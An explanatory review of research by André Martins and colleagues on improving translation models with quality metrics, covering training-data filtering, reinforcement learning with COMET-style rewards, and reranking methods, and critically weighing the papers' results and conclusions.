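# Aligning translation models with human feedback and quality metrics: the work of André Martins and colleagues

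## How translation metrics came to serve as a stand-in for human feedback

Most machine translation systems today are neural networks that learn by imitating human translations. Some researchers try to improve them further with human judgments of quality. People rate translations, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and researchers use that program to guide the translation system. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* compares the main ways of doing this. Its authors are Miguel Moura Ramos, Patrick Fernandes, António Farinhas and André Martins, all of Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. They released the preprint in November 2023 and published the paper in June 2024 in the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation's annual conference, in Sheffield.

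The paper addresses three questions about reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own outputs and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The first is whether removing poor training examples beforehand would make RL more stable, since it tends to be unstable. The second is which quality metrics (programs that score a translation automatically) make good rewards, and in particular whether metrics that don't use a human translation can compete with those that do. The third is how RL compares with reranking, which generates many candidate translations without changing the model and keeps the one with the best score, and whether the two work well together.

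Martins, the last-named author, is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Instituto Superior Técnico, which lists him as a winner of one of the University of Lisbon's scientific awards for 2026. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists him as a fellow and program director. He joined the translation company Unbabel as head of research in 2015, according to a Técnico report on a 2025 talk, and an undated notice for Técnico's *Priberam Machine Learning Lunch Seminar* lists him as Unbabel's vice president of AI research. Unbabel created COMET, the family of metrics the paper relies on most, and Martins co-authored its 2022 version. These ties are no reason to doubt the paper's numbers, but they are relevant to the paper's preference for COMET over rival metrics.

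### Training by imitation

A translation model is a probability distribution over sentences. Given a source sentence x, it assigns a probability to every possible first word of the translation, then to every possible second word given the first, and so on to the end. Maximum likelihood training (MLE) adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that the words of a human translation receive high probability. For a human translation y with L words, training minimizes

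loss(θ) = −(1/L) · Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is computed by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct word, given the source and the correct words before it, then averaging these logarithms over the sentence and flipping the sign. If the model gives every word of a ten-word translation a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives one of those words a probability of 0.01 instead, the loss rises to about 0.56.

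Once training is over there is no human translation to follow, and the system has to pick a sentence for itself. The usual rule is to look for the most probable one:

ŷ = arg max log pθ(y | x), over all possible translations y

Searching for the most probable translation is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. No computer can check every possible sentence, so systems approximate the search. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations and extends each one.

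Ramos and colleagues repeat two long-standing complaints about this approach. The first is exposure bias. During training the model continues a prefix written by a human, but in use it continues one it generated itself. An early mistake puts it in a situation absent from its training, and it may not recover. The second is that probability is a doubtful proxy for quality. MLE rewards only one human translation per sentence, although most sentences have many good ones, and if that translation is sloppy, the model learns the sloppiness. Neither formula measures whether a reader would find the output accurate or fluent.

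The obvious remedy is to optimize quality directly, which requires a score that stands in for quality on millions of sentences.

### BLEU and the trouble with paraphrase

For years, BLEU was the stand-in for human feedback. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that human evaluations could take months and proposed an "automated understudy to skilled human judges" that would cost almost nothing to run. BLEU is a lexical metric that counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a machine translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. For each length from one to four words, the usual range, BLEU takes the fraction of the machine translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the machine translation is shorter than the reference.

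An invented example shows the weakness. Suppose the reference is "the meeting was postponed until next week". The translation "the meeting was postponed until next month" is wrong, but it shares six of its seven words with the reference, five of its six pairs of adjacent words, four of its five triples and three of its four runs of four, so its BLEU score is about 81 out of 100. The translation "they have put the meeting off to next week" is right, but it scores zero because it shares only four of its nine words, two of its eight pairs, and no triples or runs of four. Most software adjusts the calculation to avoid a zero, and researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these errors average out, but the bias against rewording remains.

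In *COMET-22*, Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) compared several metrics with professional annotators' judgments of news translations from 2021. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a metric ranks all translations in the same order as the annotators and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. BLEU averaged 0.104 over three language pairs and scored 0.065 for English–German. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.104 means that BLEU agrees with the annotators on about 55 of every 100 pairs of translations, compared with 50 by chance. This makes BLEU close to random noise when used as a reward for individual sentences.

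### Metrics that learn from ratings

The alternative is to let a neural network learn what people think of translations. COMET and BLEURT, both from 2020, do this in slightly different ways, and both depend on large collections of past human judgments. Three kinds of judgment are common:

- Direct Assessment, in which annotators rate quality on a continuous scale
- HTER, in which a person corrects the machine's output and the score measures how much editing that took
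- MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained annotators mark each error and its severity. In Unbabel's version a major error weighs five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe a model that turns such judgments into a metric. It works as follows.

1. The input consists of three texts: the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference.
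2. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model with prior training on text in many languages, converts each text separately into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer of the network.
3. A weighted average over the layers leaves one vector per token, and an average over the tokens leaves one vector per text. Call these s, h and r, for source, machine translation (the "hypothesis") and reference.
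4. COMET then compares the vectors. It multiplies h with s and h with r, element by element, and takes the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|. It joins these four results to h and r in one long vector.
5. A small feed-forward network maps the long vector to a single number, the predicted rating.
6. Training minimizes the mean squared error, the average of (predicted rating − human rating)².

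The network on top of the language model trains alone for the first pass through the data, while the language model stays frozen, and then both train together. The loss has no term for shared words, so a paraphrase can score well if annotators rated similar paraphrases highly in the training data.

The first COMET models of this kind learned from HTER and MQM scores. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) added one that learned from the Direct Assessment ratings that the organizers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, collect on the competing systems. The paper also describes COMET-QE, a variant that removes the reference translation from the input and shrinks the feed-forward network to match. COMET-QE performs quality estimation (QE), which means it predicts the human rating from only the source and the machine translation.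 It can therefore score sentences that have no human translation.

A metric can work without a reference translation with little loss in quality. In 2022 tests by Rei and colleagues, COMETKIWI, a newer reference-free model, detected small but serious errors more reliably than its reference-based counterpart. The researchers suspect that when a reference is available, the network relies on lexical overlap and so misses a changed name or number in an otherwise familiar sentence.

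*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020), from Google, feeds the reference and the machine translation together into the language model BERT, without the source. One vector of BERT's output summarizes the pair, and a single linear layer turns it into a predicted rating. Training again minimizes squared error. The main addition is a warm-up stage before training on human ratings. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and automatically damaged or reworded them by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating into another language and back, and by deleting words. This produced about 6.5 million altered sentences, on which the network learned to predict signals that require no human rating, such as BLEU and whether one sentence entails the other. On the 2017 WMT data for translation into English, the warm-up raised the average Kendall's tau from 0.598 to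 0.625, compared with 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU.

These learned metrics are clearly better than BLEU, but they are not equivalent to a panel of translators. On the expert judgments of 2021, BLEU averaged 0.104, while BLEURT reached 0.278 and COMET-22 reached 0.330. Even COMET-22 put about one pair in three in the wrong order. It combines several models, and the one trained only on Direct Assessments reached 0.289. Learned metrics are also less convenient. Rei (2025), in *Robust, interpretable and efficient MT evaluation with fine-tuned metrics*, concedes that lexical metrics are light and easy to interpret, while neural ones have a reputation as "slow black-boxes".

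### Reading the scores

All these metrics produce scores that look like percentages but aren't. The table shows how Ramos and colleagues use each metric and gives the scores of their baseline models, which used MLE training on filtered data and no RL or reranking.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Use in the paper | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | reward, reranking, evaluation | 35.45 | 35.62 |
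| COMET | source and reference | reward, reranking, evaluation | 85.50 | 80.50 |
| COMET-QE | source | filtering, reward, reranking, evaluation | 42.00 | 13.50 |
| BLEURT | reference | evaluation only | 75.90 | 68.10 |

The scale of a learned metric depends on the ratings used to train it and shifts with the language pair and the text. COMET-QE scores of 42.0 for German and 13.5 for French therefore don't mean that the French translations were a third as good, and the BLEU scores for the two languages are almost equal. On a different test set, of transcribed talks, the paper's English–French baseline scores 21.7 on COMET-QE. The scale can also change between versions of the same metric. Unbabel (2023) made the scores of its new default COMET model run between 0 and 1 so that they would be easier to interpret. Scores can be safely compared between two systems on the same test set, with the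 same version of the same metric. Even then, a one-point gain on COMET is not equivalent to a one-point gain on COMET-QE.

### Whose feedback is it?

The paper presents its method as related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that helped turn language models into usable assistants. In ordinary RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the expensive part because developers must usually collect new judgments and train it from scratch for each new task.

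Translation researchers had already been collecting human ratings every year to find out which systems were best, and they built COMET and BLEURT to reduce the number of ratings they needed. The WMT training set that Sellam and colleagues used for 2019 held 147,691 rated translations. Metrics of this kind predict how a person would rate a translation, which is also what a reward model does. Ramos and colleagues could therefore use the existing COMET and COMET-QE metrics as reward models.

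No person rates any output while the translation model trains. The model produces a translation, the metric scores it, and the algorithm uses the score to update the model. The metric is a neural network that generalizes from ratings people gave to other systems' translations years earlier. The term "human-like feedback", which appears at one point in the paper, is therefore more accurate than the "human feedback" in its title.

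Feedback from a metric inherits the limits of the human ratings the metric was trained on. COMET-22 learned from Direct Assessments made between 2017 and 2020, plus a smaller set of MQM annotations. The COMET-22 paper cites evidence that Direct Assessments from non-professional crowd workers are noisy and unfit for judging very good systems. The added professional annotations cover Chinese–English, English–German and English–Russian, but not English–French, which is half of what Ramos and colleagues test. Ratings can also become outdated. Sellam and colleagues warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019, because translations had improved. RL deliberately changes a model's output, and without annotators, nobody corrects the metric if the new output falls outside what it learned to judge.

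Researchers can use a metric to select a translation model's training data, to supply the reward during training, or to choose among the trained model's candidate translations.

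## Using quality metrics to select data and reward training

### Filtering the training data

The simplest of these uses is to discard bad training examples. Large public collections of translations contain many pairs in which the translation is careless or has little to do with the source sentence, and MLE teaches the model to imitate those too. Because COMET-QE needs no reference, it can score human translations as easily as machine ones. Ramos and colleagues filtered their data in four steps:

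1. COMET-QE scored every source–reference pair in the training set.
2. The researchers ranked the pairs by score.
3. They trained a model with MLE on the highest-ranked pairs, then repeated this with larger subsets, adding 100,000 pairs at a time.
4. They kept the subset that produced the best model on development data, meaning sentences set aside for choices of this kind.

For English–German, the best subset held 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs. For English–French, it held 300,000 of more than 40 million, or less than 1%. The model, T5-Large, was already trained on a large collection of web text, which is probably why it needed so few pairs. The researchers did not filter two smaller datasets of transcribed talks, with 215,000 and 242,000 pairs, because they worried that too little would remain.

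Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues at Google found something similar at the same time. In *There's no Data Like Better Data* (2023), they used QE metrics to halve their training data and got better translations. They point out that most filters look for outright noise in web text, while QE models learn to distinguish finer grades of quality.

To find out whether those finer grades matter, Ramos and colleagues compared COMET-QE filtering with random selection and with two filters that don't use human ratings. Both of these filters measure how close the vectors for the source and the translation are. One uses MUSE, a set of word vectors aligned across languages, and the other uses XLM-R, the language model on which COMET is built. The table gives the scores after MLE training alone. It omits COMET-QE scores because, as *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) warns, a model can learn the biases of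 the metric used to filter its data.

| Training data | English–German BLEU | English–German BLEURT | English–French BLEU | English–French BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 35.04 | 74.70 | 31.49 | 66.20 |
| Random subset | 34.43 | 74.30 | 31.27 | 65.20 |
| XLM-R subset | 33.24 | 72.60 | 25.04 | 57.10 |
| MUSE subset | 35.10 | 74.30 | 35.49 | 67.50 |
| COMET-QE subset | 35.45 | 75.90 | 35.62 | 68.10 |

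XLM-R was the worst filter and COMET-QE the best, although they share a language model, so training on human ratings helped. But on English–French, MUSE came within 0.13 BLEU of COMET-QE without any ratings, so most of the French improvement seems to come from removing pairs that don't match, a fairly crude task. Human ratings made more difference for German, where MUSE barely changed BLEU and slightly lowered BLEURT.

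### Translation as a reinforcement learning problem

In RL terms, the translation model is an agent that makes one decision per word. The state is the source sentence together with the words generated so far, and the action is the choice of the next word. The reward, R, arrives when the sentence is complete and is simply the metric's score for it. Training tries to maximize the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ pθ(ŷ | x) · R(ŷ), summed over all possible translations ŷ

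Suppose a model can produce only three translations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the metric scores them 60, 80 and 90. The expected reward is 72. If training moves 0.1 of probability from the lowest-scoring translation to the highest-scoring one, the expected reward rises to 75. MLE would instead raise the probability of the translation the human wrote, regardless of its score.

No computer can carry out the sum for a real model, so RL algorithms estimate it. The oldest common method, REINFORCE, draws a random translation according to the model's probabilities, scores it, and adjusts its probability in proportion to the reward. One random draw gives a very noisy estimate, which can make training unstable. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), by Wu, Tian and colleagues, describes a standard remedy, which is to subtract an estimate of the average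 reward from each reward. Translations that score above the average then become more probable, and the others less so. The difference between a reward and the model's expected reward is called the advantage, A.

Ramos and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits the size of each change. Let ρ be the probability of a translation under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. PPO maximizes

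min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Take ε = 0.2 and a translation with a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until ρ reaches 1.2, after which there is nothing more to gain. For a translation with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 0.8. Taking the minimum of the two terms makes the objective, in the words of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), a "pessimistic bound". If an update has moved a translation in the wrong direction, the unclipped term applies and training can still correct the mistake. This matters because PPO goes over the same batch of outputs several times (four times in this case), and without a limit the model could drift far on the evidence of a few sentences.

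The experiments began with a T5-Large model that had finished MLE training, and continued with PPO using BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE as the reward.

### Beam search instead of sampling

The objective above is an average over translations drawn from the model's distribution, so random sampling estimates it without bias. Ramos and colleagues instead generated their training outputs with beam search, keeping five partial translations at a time, because sampled outputs scored lower on the metrics.

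In the three-translation example, beam search would return the translation with probability 0.5 and score 60 every time, so training would never use the one that scores 90. The average reward of beam-search outputs also does not estimate the stated objective, J(θ), though it has some merit as a measure because users see beam-search outputs and not random samples.

Low scores are also a weak reason to avoid sampling, because RL learns from the contrast between good and bad outputs. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that subtracting the average reward, which lets the model move away from poor samples, added almost 2 BLEU when the test text came from a different domain. Wu and colleagues directly compared sampling with beam search, using REINFORCE and a BLEU reward. Sampling improved on MLE by 0.20, 0.34 and 0.41 BLEU on their three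 translation tasks, while beam search improved on it by only 0.04, 0.13 and 0.13. These results may not carry over to PPO with neural rewards, but they suggest that the 2024 experiments could have achieved larger gains.

Sampling also has limits. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that a trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words at each step, so even random samples are mostly translations that were already likely under the model.

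### How much filtering and RL each contributed

The next table shows the main results. "Filtered" means the COMET-QE subset, for both MLE and RL.

| Training | English–German BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | English–French BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, MLE | 35.04 | 84.40 | 74.70 | 31.49 | 78.60 | 66.20 |
| All data, MLE, then RL on COMET | 35.05 | 85.60 | 74.40 | 35.50 | 80.40 | 67.00 |
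| Filtered, MLE | 35.45 | 85.50 | 75.90 | 35.62 | 80.50 | 68.10 |
| Filtered, MLE, then RL on BLEU | 35.55 | 86.80 | 76.10 | 36.26 | 82.10 | 67.70 |
| Filtered, MLE, then RL on COMET | 35.90 | 86.70 | 75.70 | 36.62 | 82.20 | 67.60 |
| Filtered, MLE, then RL on COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.70 | 75.90 | 36.25 | 82.40 | 68.10 |

For English–French, filtering raised BLEU by 4.13 points, and RL on the unfiltered data raised it by 4.01. RL on COMET after filtering added only another 1.00, so the two methods seem to have fixed largely the same weakness in the original French model. Filtering's share of the combined gain, about 80%, therefore depends on its being applied first. The English–German gains were far smaller, 0.41 from filtering and 0.45 from RL on COMET, and RL without filtering did not change BLEU.

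Ramos and colleagues conclude that filtering helps to make RL stable. Filtering improved final scores, and in German, RL improved BLEU only with filtering. But the paper contains neither reward curves nor repeated runs, so it doesn't show whether filtering made training steadier or results more consistent between runs.

The BLEURT results are less encouraging. These experiments never used BLEURT as a reward or a filter, so it is the most independent neural metric available. Once the data was clean, RL changed BLEURT by between −0.2 and +0.2 points for German and between −0.5 and 0 for French. It raised COMET by 1.2 to 1.9 points, so at least one of these metrics is a poor measure of RL's effect.

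### Do neural rewards beat BLEU?

Ramos and colleagues argue that neural metrics make better rewards than BLEU. In their experiments, RL on COMET or COMET-QE produced higher BLEU scores than RL on BLEU itself, and they attribute this to a more effective reward signal.

The German results make this hard to accept. If neural metrics supplied a better training signal, models trained on them should also score better on neural metrics. RL on the neural metrics scored about 0.4 points higher on BLEU than RL on BLEU, but RL on BLEU scored higher on COMET (86.8 against 86.7) and BLEURT. It even scored higher on COMET-QE than RL on COMET-QE did (45.0 against 44.7). In French the neural rewards look somewhat stronger. RL on COMET-QE scored highest on all three neural metrics and RL on COMET scored highest on BLEU, though RL on COMET-QE and RL on BLEU had equal BLEU scores. All these differences are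 between 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the paper reports no significance tests for them.

A more cautious reading is that the choice of reward made little difference in this setup. That would be less surprising if RL mostly sharpened preferences the model already had, as *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* suggests. Beam search would strengthen the effect. The comparison does support the narrower and more useful conclusion that a reward computed without a human translation worked about as well as one computed with it.

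### Rewarding individual words

If a 30-word translation gets a single mediocre score because of one mistranslated verb, the training algorithm has no direct information about which word caused the low score. Wu and colleagues had tried to fix this by rewarding each word with the change in BLEU that it caused, but they gained at most 0.05 BLEU over a single reward at the end.

Several of the same researchers, including Martins, later used a better source of feedback, xCOMET, in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2026). This neural metric marks the spans of a translation that contain errors and labels each one minor, major or critical. Each word that overlaps a span receives that span's severity, or the worst one if it overlaps several. A severity map then converts the labels to numbers, and PPO computes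 a separate advantage for each word.

Consider a ten-word translation with eight correct words, one minor error and one major error.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 × 8 + 4 + 2 = 70 |
| Standard MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 0 − 1 − 5 = −6 |

The researchers' map gives every word a positive reward, even a critical error, while the standard weights only subtract points. A longer translation can therefore get more total reward than a shorter one of the same quality. Ramos and colleagues write that PPO's clipping reduces this bias. Clipping slows every change to the model, but it doesn't remove the incentive to produce longer translations.

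The choice of map mattered a great deal. The researchers tested five on English–French talks with NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Supervised training (MLE) reached 45.63 BLEU and 86.01 on COMET-22. Word-level RL with the 8/4/2/1 map raised these to 46.58 and 87.17. The standard weights gave 45.68 and 85.97, effectively the same as supervised training, and a steep map of 25/5/1/0 cut BLEU to 41.47. The researchers' explanation is that gradual steps between rewards work better than abrupt ones. But a map of −1/−2/−4/−8 is just as gradual and scored only 45.89 and 85.90. The sign of the rewards may also matter, since negative rewards penalize every additional word.

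In this experiment, chrF, a lexical metric that counts shared runs of characters, oddly fell from 67.59 after supervised training to 60.07 with the preferred map, while BLEU rose. Ramos and colleagues argue that their reward promotes meaning over surface overlap, so good translations can move away from the reference wording. In support, they report that annotators preferred the new versions of English–German sentences on which chrF fell and xCOMET rose, but that is a different language pair, and chrF had risen overall there. In the French experiment, chrF was about 60 under all five maps. With the standard weights, it dropped by 6.9 points while each of the other five metrics stayed within 0.1 points of its supervised score. Freer wording should have lowered BLEU too, so a systematic difference in formatting or in how chrF was calculated seems at least as likely an explanation.

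The paper also includes human ratings of the results, which its predecessor lacked. Two professional translators rated 200 English–German sentences from the 2018 WMT data on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level RL | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Word-level RL | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both annotators rated RL two to three points higher than supervised training, which is better evidence for metric rewards than any automatic score. But the annotators saw no consistent advantage for word-level rewards, which all four neural metrics had scored higher on the full test set.

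Word-level rewards did better in a second study, which used newer WMT24 data and Tower, a translation system built on a large language model. The average rating with word-level rewards was 82.6, 2.3 points higher than with sentence-level rewards. The advantage was larger for longer texts, as one would expect, since a single score gives less information about each word when there are more words. However, the reward model, xCOMET, is slow, taking nearly 400 times as long per word as BLEU.

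### Training without reference translations

COMET-QE worked well as a reward, so Ramos and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might allow translation models to learn from text in one language alone, which would help languages with few existing translations. Their experiments could not show this, because every model had first been trained on human translations, and both language pairs they tested have millions of them.

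Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, tried it on 13 languages, including Basque, Yoruba and Tibetan. They took two sizes of NLLB and gave them about 1,000 English sentences with no translations. For each sentence the model samples 12 candidates. The reward is the average of two scores: COMETKIWI, the newer reference-free metric, and LaBSE, which measures how close in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a relative of PPO that calculates each candidate's advantage from the others:

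A = (reward − mean reward of the 12) / (standard deviation of the 12 rewards + 0.0001)

Scores on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, rose for all 13 languages and both model sizes. The gains ranged from 0.08 points for Arabic to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese, where NLLB started out very weak, partly because it confuses the traditional and simplified scripts. The researchers also trained the smaller model with supervision on the same 1,000 sentences and their human translations. Three passes over that data improved scores more than RL did on 10 of the 13 languages, but the average gains were fairly close, at about 2.1 points for supervised training and 1.7 for RL. RL achieved about 80% of the supervised gain without any translations, which is a good result for languages that lack them, though 1,000 translated sentences is a modest amount of supervision to compare against.

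It is less clear whether readers would notice the difference. In a small blind comparison, with one annotator and 50 sentences per language, the annotator for Traditional Chinese preferred the RL output in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. The annotators for Turkish, Bengali and Polish showed no significant preference, and the Bengali annotator chose the original slightly more often, even though RL had raised the chrF++ score by almost 2 points.

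The method also depends heavily on how well the reward model handles the language. COMETKIWI's scores barely separated good Tibetan translations from bad ones, so most of the useful signal had to come from LaBSE. In a longer training run, Tibetan translation collapsed to a chrF++ score below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trace this to the formula above. Once all 12 candidates receive nearly the same reward, the standard deviation approaches zero, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into large updates. They recommend using a held-out development set to decide when to stop training early. This requires at least a few reference translations, unless developers are willing to evaluate with the same reward model they trained with.

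Both reward models were trained on large collections of translated text, so such text is now needed to train the metric rather than the translation model. The rewards may be unreliable for a language absent from that data. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that avoids learned metrics. The model translates its output back into English and receives a reward for matching the original sentence.

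## Using quality metrics to choose among candidate translations

Filtering and RL change the translation model, while reranking only changes which of its possible outputs the user sees.

Three of the four people behind the 2024 paper, including Martins, had already studied this in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues start from an awkward fact about the usual search for the most probable translation. When beam search keeps more partial translations it searches more thoroughly, but beyond a certain point the translations get worse, and the most probable output of all is often an empty sentence. They therefore proposed using the model's probabilities only to generate candidates, and leaving the choice to neural metrics such as COMET. They compared four ways of choosing:

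- Fixed N-best reranking keeps the candidate with the highest score on a single reference-free metric, such as COMET-QE.
- Tuned N-best reranking adds up four reference-free metrics and the model's own log-probability, with weights that maximize a reference-based metric on development data.
- Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the candidate that agrees best, on average, with the other candidates.
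- A two-stage method makes a shortlist with tuned reranking and then applies MBR to it.

Annotators rated the results from 1 to 5. Asterisks mark scores significantly better than beam search.

| Method | German, news | Russian, news | German, talks | French, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Fixed N-best (COMET-QE) | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned N-best (COMET) | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
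| MBR (COMET) | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned N-best, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Human reference | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

Fixed reranking with COMET-QE came last in every column, although it raised the COMET score on all four test sets. In the Russian news translations, professional annotators found 80 critical errors with this method and 49 with beam search. The other three methods clearly helped the small models that translated talks. The large news models had less room for improvement, and none of their gains in German was significant.

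### How the two selection rules work

Ramos and colleagues used the simpler methods from this list, fixed N-best reranking and MBR, both alone and in combination. N-best reranking selects

ŷ = arg max QE(x, y), over the N candidates y

where QE is the score of a reference-free metric for source sentence x and candidate y. MBR selects

ŷ = arg max (1/N) · Σⱼ u(yⱼ, y), over the N candidates y

Here u(yⱼ, y) is the score that a reference-based metric gives to candidate y when another candidate, yⱼ, replaces the human reference. The average estimates how well y would score against a translation drawn at random from the model. This makes sense if the model is usually about right, but if most of the candidates share a mistake, a candidate with the same mistake can score well against them.

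Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, with these scores:

| Candidate | Agreement with A | With B | With C | Average (MBR) | QE score (N-best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

MBR picks A, while N-best reranking picks C. C may be an unusually good translation that the model rarely produces, or a bad one that the QE metric overrates. N-best reranking would pick it in either case. MBR gives some protection against an anomalous score, but it is biased towards typical translations.

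For each sentence, N-best reranking needs N metric scores, while MBR decoding needs N² because it compares every candidate with every other. With the 100 candidates that Ramos and colleagues generated, reranking needs 100 scores and MBR decoding needs 10,000.

The candidates came from restricted random sampling. At each step, the model sampled from the most probable words that together held 60% of the probability, and never from more than 300. The restriction matters because reranking can only select from the sampled candidates. In the 2022 experiments, reranking candidates from unrestricted sampling usually gave much worse results than ordinary beam search.

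### RL against reranking

The next table compares the methods on the 2024 paper's four datasets. Each cell gives BLEU, then BLEURT. RL uses COMET-QE as its reward, N-best reranking also uses COMET-QE, and MBR uses COMET. The baselines for the WMT data are the models trained on filtered data.

| Method | German, WMT | French, WMT | German, talks | French, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.45 / 75.9 | 35.62 / 68.1 | 32.75 / 74.8 | 41.47 / 73.3 |
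| RL | 35.96 / 75.9 | 36.25 / 68.1 | 34.53 / 74.7 | 44.56 / 72.9 |
| N-best | 31.46 / 75.9 | 29.99 / 66.2 | 32.31 / 75.6 | 42.48 / 74.0 |
| MBR | 33.58 / 76.5 | 34.89 / 69.8 | 33.33 / 75.6 | 39.04 / 75.0 |
| N-best, then MBR | 33.73 / 76.7 | 34.34 / 69.5 | 33.53 / 75.8 | 39.41 / 75.3 |
| RL, then MBR | 34.61 / 77.2 | 35.47 / 70.0 | 34.18 / 75.4 | 44.07 / 74.0 |

RL beats MBR on BLEU every time, and MBR beats RL on BLEURT every time. RL alone never lifts BLEURT above the baseline.

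The paper nevertheless concludes that RL with filtering is "significantly superior" to both MLE and reranking. The table supports this for BLEU but not for BLEURT. Since the paper also argues that BLEU is too crude to be a good reward, BLEU is an odd basis for ranking RL first. MBR's advantage on BLEURT isn't conclusive either, because BLEURT was trained on much the same kind of ratings as COMET and may make some of the same errors.

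Combining RL with MBR gives the highest BLEURT scores on the two WMT datasets. On the talks, it scores lower on BLEURT than MBR alone, and N-best reranking followed by MBR scores highest. The combination looks like a compromise between RL and MBR, since its BLEU score is higher than that of MBR alone and lower than that of RL alone on all four datasets. The compromise is most attractive for the French talks, where adding MBR to RL lowers BLEU by 0.49 points and raises BLEURT by 1.1.

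Part of the difference between RL and reranking may come from how strongly each method optimizes the metric. On the German WMT data, RL raised the COMET-QE score by 2.7 points and N-best reranking raised it by 11.8. The choice of metric also mattered far more for reranking. On the French talks, MBR scored 44.08 BLEU when it used BLEU to compare candidates and 39.04 when it used COMET, while RL scored between 44.48 and 44.58 with each of the three rewards. RL's good BLEU scores may therefore be weak evidence that training is better than selection, since this version of RL may have optimized the metric too weakly to lower BLEU much.

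A newer comparison fits that reading. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, tested Qwen2.5, a family of general-purpose language models, on English–Chinese. They applied N-best reranking with COMETKIWI and compared it with their own reproduction of an RL method. The results for the model with 3 billion parameters were:

| Method | BLEU | xCOMET |
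|---|---|---|
| Single sample, no RL | 30.4 | 70.9 |
| N-best, 8 candidates | 31.7 | 74.7 |
| RL on a QE metric | 22.9 | 69.8 |
| RL on a mix of BLEU and a QE metric | 34.3 | 72.0 |

Here reinforcement learning (RL) on a quality estimation (QE) metric alone lowered BLEU by 7.5 points. Tan and colleagues write that reranking eight candidates outperforms RL on every automatic metric, but RL with the mixed reward scores higher on BLEU. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RL on the QE metric also scored slightly higher than reranking on xCOMET (78.0 to 77.0), though far lower on BLEU.

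### When N-best reranking favors the wrong candidate

N-best reranking on the French WMT data produced the sharpest disagreement between metrics in the 2024 paper. It raised the COMET-QE score from 13.5 to 39.1 but lowered BLEU from 35.62 to 29.99 and BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2. The drop in BLEURT, a neural metric, suggests that the lower BLEU score does not just reflect freer wording.

Ramos and colleagues call this a potential overfitting effect and write that it occurs on all their datasets. When measured with BLEURT, it occurs only on this dataset. The BLEURT score did not change on the German WMT data, and it rose by 0.8 and 0.7 points on the talks. This is only mildly reassuring, because in the 2022 study BLEURT rose on all four test sets with the same kind of reranking, and the annotators still rated beam search higher.

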